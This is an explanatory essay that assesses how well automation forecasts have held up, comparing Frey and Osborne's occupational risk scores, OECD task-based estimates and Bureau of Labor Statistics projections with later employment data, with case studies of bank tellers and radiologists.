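Frey and Osborne's score of 0.98 for bookkeeping clerks applies to every bookkeeping clerk. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued that giving a whole occupation one score exaggerates the risk, because even high-risk occupations usually include much work that is hard to automate. They used a survey in which workers reported their tasks, estimated how those tasks were related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and used that relationship to give each worker a separate probability.

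Suppose a company has ten bookkeeping clerks. Three only enter invoices, while the other seven also deal with clients or train new colleagues. Frey and Osborne's method counts all ten as high-risk, but a method that assesses the tasks in each job might count only three. Using a task-based method, the share of jobs at high risk across 21 member countries of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, was 9 percent, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria. In 2018 two OECD researchers, who also assessed the tasks in each job, estimated 14 percent on average and 10 percent for the United States.

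Many people took these figures as a correction of the 47 percent. The idea behind them is sound, and Viscelli's much lower count of truckers at risk also came from looking at what drivers do besides driving. But the size of the reduction is open to dispute. Frey complained to the New Statesman that the OECD had used the Oxford labels and then published no evidence that differences between workers in the same occupation explained its lower result. Coelli and Borland, who also criticize the 47 percent estimate, partly agree with him. They think most of the gap between 47 and 9 percent arises because the survey sorts workers into only 39 broad occupation groups. If data entry keyers are grouped with office clerks who have more varied duties, both get a middling score, and fewer people end up above 0.7.

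The OECD's estimate also depends on the cut-off. IFOW's *Automation and the future of work*, the text of a 2018 reply by Frey and Osborne, quotes an OECD estimate that another 32 percent of jobs had a risk between 50 and 70 percent. Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 50 percent would raise the OECD's share of jobs at risk from 14 to 46 percent.

Frey and Osborne (2023), in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, raise a more basic objection to counting tasks, using lamplighters as an example. They point out that nobody ever built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. Electric streetlights at first had individual switches, and later engineers controlled them from substations. Someone who had assessed the lamplighter's tasks one at a time would have rated the job as safe. This is a good argument against trusting a low estimate of the jobs at risk, but it doesn't support a high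 one.

### What happened to the high-risk jobs

Besides Coelli and Borland, three other groups of researchers have compared risk scores with later employment: the OECD in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021); Wynne and Derr of the Dallas Federal Reserve in *Will AI replace your job?* (2025); and Broady, Dunson and Barr, a team led by a Chicago Federal Reserve researcher, in *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026).

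| Test | Scores | Jobs and period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | Frey and Osborne's | 701 US occupations, 2013–2018 | High risk +7%, all others +11% |
| OECD | The OECD's own | 38 occupation groups in 21 countries, 2012–2019 | Riskier half +6%, safer half +18% |
| Wynne and Derr | Frey and Osborne's | US occupations, 2013–2023 compared with 2003–2013 | No correlation between risk and the change in growth |
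| Broady and colleagues | Frey and Osborne's | 70 US occupations, 2019–2024 | High risk −3%, moderate −6%, low +8% |

Employment in the high-risk jobs grew by 7 percent between 2013 and 2018. If those jobs had been disappearing at a steady pace over twenty years, a quarter of them would have gone in that time. Personal care aides had an estimated 0.74 probability of automation, yet their number rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million in those five years. The forecast's "decade or two" ends in 2033 at the latest, so losses on the predicted scale could still come, but they would now have to happen within seven years. The employment figures don't show whether machines could do the work.

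Tests of how accurately the estimate ranked occupations gave different results. In Coelli and Borland's data, the difference in growth between high-risk and other occupations was small enough to be due to chance. The relationship between risk and growth is clearer across the full range of probabilities. Expected growth over the five years falls from 13 percent for an occupation with a probability of 0 to about 6 percent for one with a probability of 1. Occupations ranked as higher risk therefore tended to grow more slowly, but the ranking explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth between occupations.

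Coelli and Borland then tested whether the Oxford scores added anything to a simpler scheme that Levy and Murnane had helped develop in 2003. That scheme sorts jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or cognitive. Between 2013 and 2018, routine cognitive jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. Once they accounted for this difference, they could no longer detect any effect of the Oxford scores. The older scheme was the better guide for these five years, although Frey and Osborne had argued that it was inadequate for the new technology.

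The OECD result is the most favorable to risk scores, which the OECD study describes as good predictors of employment growth. The occupations that shrank included clerical support, printing and metalworking, all in the riskier half. But the scores were the OECD's own, so the result supports Frey and Osborne's only indirectly. Broad groups also make the test easier, because errors about individual occupations can cancel out. Even so, the scores were badly wrong about food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk of all 38 groups, with half of their jobs at high risk, but the second-fastest growth.

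High-risk countries did no worse than low-risk ones. The OECD thinks this may be because automation raised productivity and lowered prices, which increased demand. Recovery from the financial crisis also helped. In 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, but slow growth in high-risk jobs did not reduce this group's employment rate relative to other groups. The group's share of the working-age population also fell by 4 percentage points. Someone could therefore have correctly predicted weak demand for low-skilled work and still been wrong about who would be out of work.

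Wynne and Derr's test is harder to pass than the others because it looks for a change in an occupation's growth. If an occupation shrank by 20 percent in each of the two decades, Coelli and Borland's method would count it as declining, which supports a high risk score, but Wynne and Derr's would record no change. Their method can therefore detect a new wave of automation but not the continuation of an old one. It may also have missed some losses because the earlier decade included the recession of 2008–2009. Construction and factory jobs, many of which Frey and Osborne rated high-risk, declined sharply then, and their recovery could have hidden the effects of automation after 2013. Wynne and Derr also found no link between the risk scores and the errors in official employment projections.

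The Chicago figures need the most care. Broady and colleagues did not use all 702 occupations. They began with 80 that another team had singled out as having the most or the least use for an AI assistant, and could match 70 of them to the Oxford scores. Their sample leaves out cashiers, bookkeeping clerks, general office clerks and heavy-truck drivers, all high-risk occupations with a great many workers. The averages also give every occupation the same weight, so models (the kind who pose for photographs) count as much as customer service representatives. Employment of models rose by 131 percent. The published changes for each occupation make it possible to see how much such outliers matter:

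| Risk group | Occupations | Average change | Average without the fastest-growing occupation | Median change | Share that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | −6% | −3.5% | 58% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | −8% | −7.5% | 61% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +5% | +0.5% | 50% |

Low-risk occupations did better than the others on every measure, but half of them shrank, and the typical one hardly grew. High-risk occupations did no worse than moderate-risk ones, although they included some of the steepest declines, such as telemarketers (down 51 percent) and switchboard operators (down 47 percent). The period also includes the pandemic, which hit some occupations much harder than others for reasons unrelated to computers.

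Together, the tests suggest that Frey and Osborne's list was slightly better than chance at predicting which jobs would grow slowly, mainly because it rated routine office work as risky. The base rates in the government's own projections show how often occupations shrink regardless of their score.

### Writers and roofers change places

The ranking looks worse as a guide to what AI can do now. Frey and Osborne gave writers a 4 percent probability of computerisation and roofers 90 percent. The 80 occupations in the Chicago study came from Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), who analyzed 200,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, in 2024. They gave each occupation an "AI applicability score" based on how much of its work people brought to Copilot and how successfully Copilot helped. The score is not a probability, so only the order can be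 compared:

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | AI applicability score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Political scientists | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Editors | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Cement masons | 0.94 | 0.01 |

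Wynne and Derr compared the Oxford scores with a different measure of exposure to language models and also found little correlation. Telemarketers were the only occupation near the top of both lists.

The order changed because progress on the bottlenecks was uneven. In 2013 Frey and Osborne used a subtle joke as an example of something a computer would struggle to produce. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's jokes as at least as funny as jokes by humans. They also cite a test of emotional intelligence on which several language models averaged 82 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. Robots have improved too, and one humanoid can now pick up an object after dropping it. But language models have been much easier to put to use, because an office worker needs only a browser to try one.

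Part of the contrast comes from the measure. Copilot can't lay shingles, so a roofer's score would be close to zero however good robots became. The table is strong evidence that Frey and Osborne were wrong about writing and analysis, but much weaker evidence that they were wrong about roofing, although the number of roofers did rise by 5 percent between 2019 and 2024.

The method could also miss risks that Frey and Osborne had recognised, as it did with programming. They wrote in the 2013 paper, "Even the work of software engineers may soon largely be computerisable", but their classifier gave developers of software applications a probability of 4 percent. The nine ratings could not capture two points they mentioned in the same passage, that software can check much of its own output and that large databases of code would be available to learn from.

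"The Future of Employment" also concluded that computers would mainly replace people in low-wage jobs that required little education. In the Chicago data, the occupations with the highest AI applicability scores paid an average of $77,000 in 2024, compared with $70,000 for those with the lowest. Employment in the high-scoring occupations had grown by 4 percent since 2019, though that period ends too early to settle what AI has done to jobs. A government that had used the 2013 list to decide whom to retrain could have moved people out of roofing and into graphic design, which was listed with an 8 percent probability of automation, just before image generators arrived.

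### The authors' second look

Ten years after the original paper, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated what machines would soon be able to do. They acknowledged that they had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low-risk, and accepted that AI could now do some creative work and many social tasks that did not require meeting in person. They even wrote that "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be automated". They now expected travel agents to vanish, along with telemarketers and call center operators, although in 2013 they had given travel agents only a 10 percent probability of automation.

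Frey and Osborne did claim one success. Their 2013 paper had rated fashion models at high risk of automation, and within a few years companies were generating digital models in large numbers. But employment of human models more than doubled in the Chicago data, so the rating was right about what the technology could do and would have been a terrible forecast of employment.

Frey and Osborne still expected parts of all three bottlenecks to limit automation. They argued that companies would want people for relationships built on trust and for physical work in unpredictable places, where a mistake can kill someone. They also doubted that AI could produce anything radically original, and Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs".

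Their expectations for workers had changed more. They now compared generative AI, which produces text and images, to Uber, rather than seeing it mainly as a way to replace people. Satellite navigation had made it unnecessary to know a city's streets, so many more people could work as drivers. In cities where Uber arrived, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent, but the number of jobs did not fall. They expected writers, designers and programmers to face similar competition from less skilled people using AI tools. Job counts cannot test this forecast because it is about pay.

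In their reassessment, Frey and Osborne also thought language models might already be close to their limits, because developers were running out of training text and costs were high. They expected people to keep editing most of what the models produced, and novices to gain the most. In programming, this forecast was out of date within three years. By early 2026, according to Broady and colleagues, Spotify had announced that most of its developers no longer needed to write code and only reviewed what AI had written.

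Frey and Osborne made their forecast conditional on "the absence of major breakthroughs". By their own account, their belief in 2013 that creative and social work was safe also depended on no major unforeseen leaps. Such a forecast is very hard to score without a definition of a breakthrough, because anything that proves it wrong can count as one.

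## Government projections of occupations and how often jobs shrink

Every year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations, and its figures are much less dramatic than Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. Job seekers, school counselors and state governments use them to decide which occupations are worth training for. Because the Bureau projects how many jobs there will be, and not only what machines could do, as Frey and Osborne did, anyone can check its record against later counts.

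### How the Bureau makes a projection

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook chapter *Employment Projections*, the Bureau's basic method for projecting employment has changed little since the late 1970s. Its economists start by projecting how many people will be available for work. They then project the size of the economy, what consumers, businesses and governments will buy, how much each industry will produce, and how many workers it will need. Finally, they divide each industry's workers among occupations.

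Suppose an insurance industry employs 1,000 people, including 100 claims clerks, and the Bureau expects it to grow to 1,100. If clerks kept their 10 percent share, there would be 110 of them. But if the Bureau's economists expect software to reduce that share to 8 percent, they project 1,100 × 0.08 = 88 clerks, 12 percent fewer than today. They may also change a share because the industry's products change, another firm or occupation takes over the work, or workers become more productive. In the employment formula, the industry's growth reflects *g*, and the change in share covers *a* and *d* together.

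The Bureau assumes that the economy will be at full employment in the final year of its projection. The total number of jobs it projects therefore depends mostly on how many people will want to work. That total would be much the same even if technological unemployment were coming, so it is not evidence against a forecast of mass unemployment. The Bureau's views about technology show only in how it divides the jobs among industries and occupations.

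The Bureau of Labor Statistics also assumes that technology will advance at about its past pace, partly because machines have usually displaced workers more slowly than technologists expected. The technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026) adds a reason specific to AI. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, output would be higher but projected employment would stay the same. If it raised productivity more in some industries than in others, jobs would shift between them, but the Bureau has no data on which industries those would be and considers adjusting for this "highly speculative".

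This is a reasonable way to build a baseline, but the Bureau says its methods are "not designed for extremely rapid structural change", which is the possibility that worries people most. It calls its figures projections, not forecasts, because they describe what would happen if its assumptions held. People choosing a career use them as forecasts anyway, so it is fair to score them that way.

### Occupations that automation writers chose as examples

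*Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (Handel 2022), a study published by the Bureau, tested the projections on jobs whose growth should have been especially hard to predict. It covered 27 occupations cited as examples of vulnerable jobs in four well-known works on automation: Frey and Osborne's paper, a McKinsey report, a book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, and a book by Martin Ford.

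Some of the examples in this literature were weak from the start. One writer credited tax software with doing the jobs of "hundreds of thousands" of tax preparers, but the occupation never had as many as 100,000 people in official statistics. In 2012 a start-up demonstrated a machine that supposedly made 350 hamburgers an hour, and some people thought fast food employment could fall by 25 to 50 percent by about 2030. Fast food employment grew by 30 percent between 2008 and 2018.

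The 27 occupations made up about a fifth of all US jobs. In 2009 the Bureau projected that, as a group, they would grow by 7.8 percent from 2008 to 2018, and they grew by 7.5 percent. (The comparison really covers 26, because the Bureau had no separate figures for public relations specialists.)

Such a close match was partly luck. The Bureau expected total US employment to grow by 10.1 percent, and it grew by only 6.6 percent. So the Bureau had expected the group to grow more slowly than the economy, when in fact it grew slightly faster. The projections for individual occupations were often far off:

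| Occupation | Change 1999–2009 | Projected 2008–18 | Actual 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| News analysts and reporters | −19.6% | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Customer service representatives | +22.7% | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Laborers and freight movers | +4.9% | −0.8% | +27.5% |
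| Interpreters and translators | +193.3% | +22.2% | +49.4% |

The figures for 1999–2009 come from a narrower survey that leaves out the self-employed. Across the 26 occupations, the average error was 15 percentage points, and the Bureau got the direction wrong for ten of them. The group total came out right because errors in opposite directions canceled, so it was little help to someone training for a single occupation, such as ticket agent.

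The errors were also in the opposite direction from what writers on automation predicted. Companies brought robots into warehouses during this decade, but the number of laborers and freight movers grew by more than 600,000, perhaps because of online shopping. Customer service gained 720,000 jobs even though callers increasingly reached automated voice systems or workers abroad.

### When the job title changes

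Some of the largest errors are partly due to job titles. The number of programmers fell by 176,000 from 2008 to 2018, while the number of software engineers working on applications rose by 429,000, far more than the Bureau had expected. The Bureau was badly wrong about programmers alone, but its projection for programmers and both of its categories of software engineer combined was close, with a projected increase of 21.2 percent and an actual increase of 20.9 percent. The Bureau's researchers attributed most of the projected decline in programmers after 2019 to offshoring, but in its list of factors for 2024–34 the Bureau also says that other computer occupations are taking over programming tasks. The totals don't show how many programmers lost their work and how many got a new title.

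New job titles can also exaggerate growth. The Bureau counted 33,200 data scientists in 2019, including a few other mathematical occupations, and projected 43,400 for 2029. By 2024 there were 245,900, many of whom were probably doing work that employers had previously called something else.

Changes in the official list of occupations make comparisons over long periods even harder. For 2008–18, the Bureau could not compare 81 of 840 occupations. Handel left chief executives and executive secretaries out of a list of the biggest job losses because most of their apparent decline came from a change in how the Bureau coded inflated job titles.

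### How often occupations shrink

Handel also followed 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018, whether or not anyone had called them vulnerable. This gives a base rate for job loss:

| Average change per decade, 1999–2018 | Number of occupations | Share of occupations | Share of 1999 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrank by 50% or more | 21 | 3% | 1% |
| Shrank by 25% or more | 101 | 15% | 9% |
| Shrank at all | 282 | 42% | 33% |
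| Grew by 50% or more | 55 | 8% | 3% |

Occupations often shrink, but they rarely shrink steeply, especially large ones. Among occupations with more than 250,000 jobs in 1999, those that shrank by a quarter or more per decade had only 5 percent of the jobs. An occupation that loses 25 percent of its jobs in each of two decades loses 44 percent overall (0.75 × 0.75 = 56 percent remaining). Handel compares this with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, read as a forecast of jobs lost.

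Occupations that lost more than 5 percent of their jobs lost a total of 8.5 million over the 19 years, or 7.4 percent of all jobs in 1999. Other occupations gained more than 28 million. Trade and offshoring caused some of the losses, so technology alone accounts for fewer. Old inventions caused most of the steepest declines. The number of word processors and typists fell by 80 percent, decades after the first personal computers appeared, and telephone operators fell by 90 percent.

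A forecaster who gave every occupation a 15 percent chance of shrinking by a quarter in a decade would have a Brier score of about 0.13. Any forecast that lists specific jobs as likely to decline should have to score better than that. The base rate is limited because averaging over 19 years hides occupations that fell sharply in one decade and recovered in the next, and because it describes a period when AI did very little office work.

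The Bureau of Labor Statistics' record looks modest next to simple rules such as always predicting growth. For 2008–18, the Bureau correctly projected whether an occupation would grow or shrink 78 percent of the time. Always predicting growth would have been right for 58 percent of occupations over Handel's period. According to the Bureau's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* (2026), it correctly projected the direction of 86 percent of occupational groups for 2014–24. But 18 of the 22 major groups grew, so always predicting growth would have been right for 82 percent of them.

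The Bureau also compares its projections with those of what it calls a naive model, which assumes that every occupation keeps its share of total employment. In both decades, the Bureau's total error in those shares was about 7 percent smaller than the naive model's, so its research into individual occupations improved the projections only slightly.

### Do the projections lag behind technology?

Frey and Osborne argued that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections lag behind technology. If they were right, the Bureau's employment projections would have been too high for the occupations that new technology affected most.

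Handel's data allow a rough comparison of two groups of occupations. In ten of them, including cleaners and fast food workers, earlier computers had probably had little effect on employment, so any losses would suggest an effect of robots and AI. The Bureau projected growth of 8.7 percent for these ten, and they grew by 13.9 percent. It projected growth of 7.1 percent for the other occupations, which older software and the internet had already affected, but they grew by only 2.7 percent. Of the 16 of these with usable figures, 12 did worse than projected, and 11 still did worse after allowing for the Bureau's overestimate of total employment.

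So the objection is wrong for robots and AI up to 2018 but partly right for older technology. Even with older technology, the biggest errors had other causes. The Bureau's researchers attributed the decline in telemarketing mostly to "do not call" lists and caller ID. Ticket agents are a better example of a lag. The Bureau still expected the occupation to grow after websites had taken over many of its functions and it had lost more than a third of its jobs between 1999 and 2009.

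For all four shrinking occupations in the table, assuming the previous decade's decline would repeat would have been more accurate than the Bureau's projection, though the same method would have been very inaccurate for interpreters. The Bureau's errors on the shrinking occupations seem to have come more from expecting existing declines to slow than from overlooking new inventions. It again expected declines to slow in 2019–29, projecting declines of 9 percent for programmers, 14 percent for telemarketers and 3 percent for ticket agents.

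The Bureau can project a decline before it shows up in the data. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes how the Bureau foresaw that digital cameras would replace film and projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014. The number fell by 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800, so the Bureau projected only about a third of the decline. In the 2010s, it correctly decided against a similar adjustment for truck drivers.

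Veneri (1997) also reported that the Bureau's projections for 1995 were too conservative, although they got the direction right for all nine major occupational groups. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, estimates that the Bureau has historically underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three.

Some of this caution is sensible. A forecaster who knows that a few occupations will collapse, but not which ones, should project a moderate decline for many of them. But the Bureau publishes a single number for each occupation, without a range or a probability, so a reader can't tell whether the Bureau is confident in a projected 10 percent decline or is averaging very different possibilities.

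### AI in the newest projections

The Bureau's 2019–29 projections are past their halfway point, and by 2024 several occupations that use AI had already moved well away from them. The last column of this table comes from the Bureau's 2024–34 projections:

| Occupation | Projected 2019–29 | Actual 2019–24 | Projected 2024–34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −2.0% | −6.8% | −5.5% |
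| Interpreters and translators | +20.0% | −2.7% | +1.7% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +10.4% | +11.4% | +0.2% |
| Personal financial advisors | +4.4% | +24.0% | +9.6% |

Customer service lost more than three times as many jobs in five years as the Bureau had expected it to lose in ten. The number of interpreters fell slightly, though the Bureau had projected fast growth. But employment of paralegals and financial advisors had already passed the levels projected for 2029, so the Bureau's projections were again too high for some occupations and too low for others. The pandemic fell in the middle of this period, and AI can't explain all of the changes.

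For 2024–34 the Bureau kept its assumption about the overall pace of technology and adjusted its projections for individual occupations where it saw a reasonable case that AI would affect them. It expects claims adjusters to decline by 5.1 percent as software estimates damage from photographs, and medical transcriptionists by 4.9 percent. It expects the number of software developers to grow by 15.8 percent, partly because companies will want AI systems built. Of the two dozen occupations it lists as examples of AI's effects, procurement clerks have the steepest projected decline, at 8.7 percent. That is quite a mild effect compared with 1999 to 2018, when 15 percent of all occupations shrank at a rate of at least 25 percent a decade.

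The 2025–35 edition, released on August 27, 2026, makes similar projections. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total employment will grow by 3.5 percent, while office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, or 4 percent. It expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3 percent, down from 10.1 percent in the previous edition. The steepest decline in its *Fastest declining occupations* is 34.4 percent, for word processors and typists. No occupation is projected to lose half its jobs over the decade, although 21 shrank at that rate between 1999 and 2018. In a technical note, the Bureau acknowledges that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has in the past.

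The Bureau published this edition with *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sort occupations into four levels of exposure. It combined five existing measures, including the scores from "GPTs are GPTs" and scores based on Copilot conversations. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the highest category. The Bureau states that a category is not a forecast of job growth or decline, and it keeps the categories separate from the projections. The theoretical scores behind the categories describe AI as of mid-2023 or earlier.

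Early job counts show a small effect. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent from May 2024 to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. The 18 occupations have about 10 million jobs in total, and the heaviest losses were among customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople. At that pace, the group would lose about 2 percent of its jobs in a decade, which is consistent with the gradual decline the Bureau expects. One year is too short to show whether the pace will last.

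## Bank tellers and radiologists: when automated tasks did not end the job

When automation lowers prices, customers may buy so much more that employers need extra staff. The employment formula (1 + g)(1 − a × d) leaves out this effect. How much more customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent.

Suppose output per worker rises by x percent. If labor makes up a share s of the cost of the product, the cost falls by about s × x percent. If firms pass the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by the same amount, and with an elasticity of e, sales rise by e × s × x percent. Meanwhile, each unit takes about x percent less labor to produce. The net effect is

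change in employment ≈ (e × s − 1) × x

In a print shop where wages are half of the cost (s = 0.5), new software that raises output per worker by 10 percent would lower prices by 5 percent. If the elasticity of demand (e) is 3, customers order 15 percent more and employment grows by about 5 percent. If e is 1, they order only 5 percent more and employment shrinks by about 5 percent. The break-even elasticity, at which employment stays the same, is 1 ÷ s, or 2 here. In a business where labor is a tenth of the cost, it would be 10, because even a large saving in labor hardly changes the price.

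The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it assumes that people still do part of the work. Bessen (2018) points out in *AI and Jobs* that demand stops mattering for an occupation once machines do all of its work. Such complete automation has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared mainly because of automation.

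### Cash machines and bank tellers

The first American cash machine opened on Long Island in 1969. According to the banking software company MX, a New York Times article in 1973 reported that cash machines would replace up to 75 percent of tellers. In the early 1990s, Andersen Consulting predicted that banks would lose 250,000 jobs, a fifth of the total, by 2000. American Banker's *Farewell to 250,000 Bank Jobs* lists mergers and new competitors among the reasons. In August 1995, Deloitte & Touche forecast that up to 450,000 bank jobs would disappear within five years and half of all branches within ten. The Spokesman-Review's *Electronic Banking Will Zap Branches* reported that Deloitte expected customers to move from tellers to cash machines and then online. About 840,000 people worked in branches at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Predicts 50% Reduction in Branches*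 (1995).

The number of bank offices reached a record 99,550 in 2009, according to official figures reported by Finextra. *In the money* (Rieley, 2018), a Bureau of Labor Statistics article, reports that teller employment grew by 11.6 percent between 1997 and 2007.

The usual explanation comes from *Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015). Cash machines made branches cheaper to run by reducing the number of tellers the average urban branch needed from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks responded by opening more branches to compete for market share, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling loans and other services, which made the remaining work more valuable to the bank.

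A fall from 20 to 13 tellers per branch and a 43 percent rise in branches imply about 7 percent fewer tellers in urban branches (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). Branches would have had to increase by 54 percent to keep the number level. Cash machines also did not cause all of the growth in branches. Many states relaxed their limits on branches during the 1980s and 1990s, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2015). If banks would have opened many of those branches anyway, the case is weaker evidence that automation creates its own demand.

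People who cite tellers as an example of job growth also tend to start counting too early. There were just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. But a commentary in Fortune (2026) describes employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. If so, most of the doubling happened in the 1970s, when cash machines were still rare. Teller employment therefore held up for about 30 years despite the machines.

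### The phone and the branch

The number of tellers then fell. The 2007 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, the 2016 figure from Rieley, and the others from later Bureau publications. The figures are drawn from two official series, so small differences between them mean little.

| Year | Tellers |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 608,000 |
| 2016 | 503,000 |
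| 2020 | 424,000 |
| 2025 | 339,000 |
| 2035 (projected) | 295,000 |

The number of bank teller jobs fell 44 percent in 18 years. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, argues that cash machines took over tasks inside the branch, while phones let customers do without the branch. Cash machines were everywhere long before the decline began around 2010, which fits this explanation. The Richmond Fed also links a jump in branch closures to online and mobile banking. Oks's argument resembles Frey and Osborne's point about lamplighters.

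Closures explain only part of the loss, however. Reg Report's *Large banks continue control of more than four-in-five of all deposit dollars* (2025) gives just over 76,000 bank offices in June 2025, 24 percent below the 2009 peak. Since teller employment fell by 44 percent, the number of tellers per office must have fallen by roughly a quarter. Phones probably also caused some of that decline, by keeping customers away from the branches that stayed open. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects video kiosks and more capable cash machines to reduce staffing, so machines inside the branch may yet replace some tellers, as people feared in 1973.

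Politicians have misread the record in both directions. In 2011 President Obama used cash machines as an example of technology displacing workers, when teller employment was still close to its peak. Vice President J. D. Vance has since said that there are more tellers now than when the cash machine was created. Oks calls this false, but cites recent figures that cover only full-time tellers. With part-timers included, there were 339,000 tellers in 2025, slightly more than in 1970. Vance may therefore be correct, but the occupation has lost over 260,000 jobs since 2007, so his comparison is a poor reason for optimism about it.

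The 1973 forecast was wrong about cash machines. Calling it early would credit the forecasters with foreseeing phones that nobody had invented, and the number of tellers is still far from 75 percent below its 1970 level. Someone who became a teller at 25 in 1973 would have been 62 when the decline began. Deloitte deserves more credit for its 1995 forecast because it expected customers to bank electronically from outside the branch, but it was some 15 years too early and overestimated the size of the change. Thirty years later, the number of branches has not fallen by half, and NCRC's *Bank branch trends for 2026 (2nd quarter)* reports that the national total has started to grow again.

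Even forecasters who predicted the decline underestimated it. In 2018 Rieley warned that tellers had survived one round of automation but should now expect job losses. The Bureau projected a loss of 41,800 jobs from 2016 to 2026. By 2025 the loss was 163,500, nearly four times the projection.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as calling it "just completely obvious" that deep learning, the method of training such networks, would do better than radiologists within five years, although "it might be 10 years". *Why do we still have so many radiologists?* (Smith, 2025) reports that he also compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off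 a cliff and has not yet looked down.

Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction about what machines would do from his advice to stop training people. A narrow version of the prediction was arguably true before Hinton spoke. Bessen had written in 2015 that computers could diagnose breast cancer from X-rays at least as well as the average radiologist. But radiologists deal with many kinds of scan and hundreds of conditions. Eight years after the forecast, a doctor in training wrote in The New Republic that deep learning still could not do a radiologist's job. If "completely obvious" means a probability of 95 percent, the five-year forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible.

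The ten-year version of Hinton's forecast, which ran out in 2026, is harder to judge because he did not define "better". *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumors and move urgent scans to the front of the queue. Some also draft interpretations. Software may well beat a typical radiologist on average for certain images, but according to Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist cited in Smithsonian Magazine, it would still make some mistakes a human would not.

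The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital system in Minnesota, had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Mayo may have grown for its own reasons, but other evidence also points to growing demand for radiologists. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the job site Indeed had more radiology openings in 2025 than five years earlier, and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5 percent growth in radiology employment from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), so hospitals have a strong financial incentive to replace radiologists if they can.

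The shortage continued into late 2026. Diagnostic Imaging's *Embracing the Potential of AI in Radiology* (2026) recommends AI as a way to cope with it. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) cites a shortfall of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technicians operate the scanners but do not interpret the results, so this shortfall is weak evidence about Hinton's forecast, though it does suggest strong demand for scans.

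A medical graduate who ignored Hinton's advice and began the usual five years of radiology training in 2017 would have finished in 2022 with a choice of jobs. A writer in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. If many did, the predictions made the shortage of radiologists worse.

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

The experts CNN interviewed attributed the demand for radiologists to an aging population and doctors' growing use of scans in diagnosis. In the original formula, this means *g* was large for reasons unrelated to AI. The elasticity formula is probably not the main explanation, because patients seldom choose a scan by its price, and a radiologist's time is only part of the cost, along with the scanner and the technicians. If that time were a fifth of the cost, *e* would have to exceed 5 for AI to create jobs by making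 scans cheaper.

With such growth, AI can save radiologists a lot of time without reducing the number hospitals need. Suppose the number of scans rises by 4 percent a year, or 48 percent in a decade. If AI lets each radiologist handle 20 percent more scans, hospitals need 1.48 ÷ 1.2 = 1.23 times as many radiologists. If it lets them handle 50 percent more, hospitals need about as many as before. Tools that save this much time already exist for particular tasks. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes one at the Mayo Clinic that saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image.

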